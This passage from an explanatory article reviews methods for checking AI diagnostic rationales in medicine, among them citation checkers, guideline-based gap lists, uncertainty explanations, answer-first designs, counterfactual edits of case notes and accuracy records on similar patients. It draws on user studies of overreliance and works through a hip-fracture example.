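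"Faithful" has an unusual meaning here, because the checks compare the rationale with the patient's record and not with what produced the prediction. The scores carry some information about the prediction, but the sentences of reasoning are arguments that a separate model writes afterwards.

Li and colleagues trained the step checker on rationales that another model had corrupted, for instance by changing a number or citing the wrong note. The checker ranked the original above a corrupted copy 98.8% of the time, but it was much worse at detecting ordinary mistakes. When it ranked ten model-written rationales for each of 300 patients, the lowest-ranked rationales passed a test of their reasoning 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the other nine. The top-ranked ones passed only 57% of the time, so a high rank is weak evidence that a rationale is sound.

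In a pilot, seven medical students rated these rationales 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for a plain prediction and explanation. Six of the seven preferred them, but the students found them less usable than the plain version, perhaps because of the extra scores and flags. The students couldn't see the patients' records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct, so the pilot can't show whether the quotations or flags help anyone catch a mistake. Li and colleagues also warn that a fluent, well-cited rationale can cause automation bias.

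### Looking for what is missing

Quotations don't help with facts that the rationale leaves out. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) looks for these gaps by starting from the diagnosis. It uses guidelines to build a profile of each lung disease, listing the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, the diseases it resembles, and the tests a doctor needs before settling on it. When a model proposes a disease, the software compares the model's reasoning with the profile and marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. It treats a test that nobody has done as missing, not as negative.

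For the woman with the broken hip, such a list might show that a clot in the lung hasn't been excluded and that the lung arteries haven't been scanned. That would be more useful than a fifth reason to diagnose fat embolism. But somebody has to write the profiles and keep them current, and a physician may start ignoring the list if most of its unresolved items don't matter for her patient. A profile also can't reveal a mistake in the guidelines it is based on.

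### Offering different explanations

Another approach is to explain the same answer in more than one way. Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, covers explanations given as highlighted passages, prose and chains of thought, and argues that no single form suits every task. One of its methods explains why a model is uncertain by finding phrases in the evidence that agree or conflict, then having the model describe how they affect its confidence. A physician might read that the petechiae favour fat embolism while the missed doses favour a clot, which tells her more than "70% confident" would.

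The thesis compares two versions of this method. The version that stuck more closely to the extracted phrases was more faithful to the model's uncertainty, but people found the looser version more helpful. A hospital that chose between them by asking its physicians which was more helpful might therefore pick the less faithful one.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of uncertainty on 208 people without special expertise. Each person saw eight factual claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its confidence and two source documents they could open with one click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People could either use the verdict or say that it needed more research.

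| | Explanation of uncertainty | Explanation of the verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the source documents | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows weren't statistically significant. The third row is more striking because explanations made people much less likely to read all the evidence. Reading less may have been efficient, since these people relied on wrong verdicts about as often as those who had read more. But it would be risky if the explanation left out something in the document they hadn't opened.

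Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether combining several would help. It does suggest that sources should be easy to open. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time, whereas 64% of the people in this experiment opened both documents for every claim.

### Answering separately first

Several of the German trainees worked out a diagnosis before they asked an AI system for one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a version of this with 199 lay people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

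Taken together, the three delaying designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so the designs may do least for those most inclined to accept an answer without thinking.

Getting people to follow wrong advice less often may not help if they also follow right advice less often. According to Zhu and colleagues, this study and later ones found less overreliance but not more appropriate reliance. Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients, and committing to a diagnosis first reduces how often physicians follow its right answers from 90% to 85% and its wrong answers from 60% to 50%. They will avoid one wrong answer and reject four or five more right ones. That could still be worthwhile if they respond to a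 disagreement by ordering a scan, but not if they just keep their first diagnosis. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini describe this tendency to stick to one's own answer as a reason clinicians use AI too little.

In the dermatology study, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Committing first probably helps most by showing the physician where she and the model disagree, so she knows what to check.

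The hospital can also run the model on the notes twice, once without the first doctor's diagnosis and once with it, and show the physician both answers. Showing only the answer produced without the diagnosis would be a mistake, because a colleague's diagnosis is often good evidence.

### Changing one detail and asking again

A physician can also test a rationale by editing the case. Suppose the model says that the woman with the broken hip has fat embolism and gives the petechiae as its main reason for preferring this to a clot. The software changes one detail at a time and runs each version 20 times, with these invented results:

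| Version of the notes | Fat embolism | Clot in the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 2 |
| "Petechiae on the chest" becomes "no rash" | 7 | 13 |
| "Missed four doses of blood thinner" becomes "received every dose" | 19 | 1 |
| Left hip becomes right hip | 17 | 3 |

The petechiae clearly affect the answer, as the rationale implied. This gives the physician a reason to look at the spots again, because if they are only bruises, the model's answer would probably be a clot. The effect doesn't prove that the woman has fat embolism, or that the model connects the petechiae with it for the reason it gave.

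Changing the missed doses hardly affected the answer, which is harder to interpret. The model may not have used them, or the petechiae may have outweighed them. The physician could test this by making the same change in the version with no rash, where the two diagnoses are closer. If the split stayed near 7 to 13, the model probably gives the missed doses little weight.

The firmest conclusions come from changing facts that the rationale doesn't mention. If the rationale never mentioned the woman's age, but changing her age reliably changed the diagnosis, the rationale would have left out something that mattered. If the diagnosis stayed the same, the rationale could still be incomplete, because the model might be relying on another fact that nobody thought to change.

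Asking the model only once can be misleading. If it gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, two runs on identical notes will disagree 32% of the time. Software can handle the repetition, but the physician has to choose which details to change, and choosing well takes some medical knowledge.

### Showing the model's record on similar cases

Beside a model's rationale, a hospital can display how often the model has been wrong about similar patients, which the rationale itself can't show. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for physicians, based on a controlled study of 272 people. The participants in that study, originally reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), were members of the public who guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year.

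The AI system was right about 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model to group people by where the AI system tended to make mistakes. For each case, they then displayed the system's accuracy for the relevant group, such as "82.5% for similar individuals".

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the system's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
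| Prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and its record on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The record was therefore useful, but no more useful than an ordinary confidence score. Someone who copied every prediction would have scored 80%.

The researchers chose the cases so that half of the wrong predictions came with a low figure, which warned people, and half with a high one, which reassured them. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, this is how the two figures changed the odds of following it:

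| | Confidence | Record on similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| Prediction wrong, figure low | 0.61 times | 0.55 times |
| Prediction wrong, figure high | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

When the system was wrong but confident, people who saw the record followed the system more often than people who saw only its prediction. They may have followed it less often than people who saw a confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups. The original results therefore don't support Gurney and colleagues' description of the record as especially valuable in such cases.

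Other tasks may give different results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing a task called RAVEN were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5% to 60.5% of the time with an AI system's predictions. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities did not detectably change their accuracy.

A record of how often the model is right for similar patients could still help a physician interpret a flaw in a rationale. Suppose she finds mistakes as often as the two physicians who read GPT-4's rationales did. An answer with a flawed rationale would then have an 84% chance of being right if the model is right for 95% of similar patients, but only a 29% chance if it is right for 60% of them.

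The hospital has to decide what counts as similar. "Patients over 75 who became breathless within two days of hip surgery" is a more relevant group than "patients with breathlessness", but a much smaller one. If the model was right for 80 of 100 similar patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%, but if it was right for 8 of 10, the interval widens to about 49% to 94%. Someone also has to find out what was really wrong with each patient, and an update to the model can make the record out of date.

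### What checking costs

Several of these remedies use a second model to save the physician some work, which helps most when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. If a checker catches 80% of mistakes whatever their cause, 20 will remain. But if the checker would make half of those mistakes itself, because both models learned the same false claim or read the same misleading note, it may catch none of those 50. It will still catch 40 of the other 50, so 60 mistakes will remain in total. A checker from another developer may share fewer errors with the first model, but it can't examine the patient either.

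The physician needs time to check a rationale. When Warren and colleagues piloted their experiment, they set no time limit and asked people whether each claim was true. People often ignored the AI system and read the documents instead, because they could answer without it. The researchers had to add a five-minute limit and change the question to get people to pay attention to the system.

A hospital could end up in the same position. Suppose a diagnosis takes a physician 12 minutes without AI, reading a rationale takes one minute, and checking it thoroughly takes another ten. If she checks every rationale, the system saves her one minute per patient. If she checks one in five, it saves her nine minutes on average but leaves four-fifths of the answers unchecked. She should probably check the cases where the model has a poor record, where its answer differs from her own, or where a mistake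 would be most dangerous. The woman with the broken hip would be one of those cases, and looking at the spots on her chest again takes only a few seconds.
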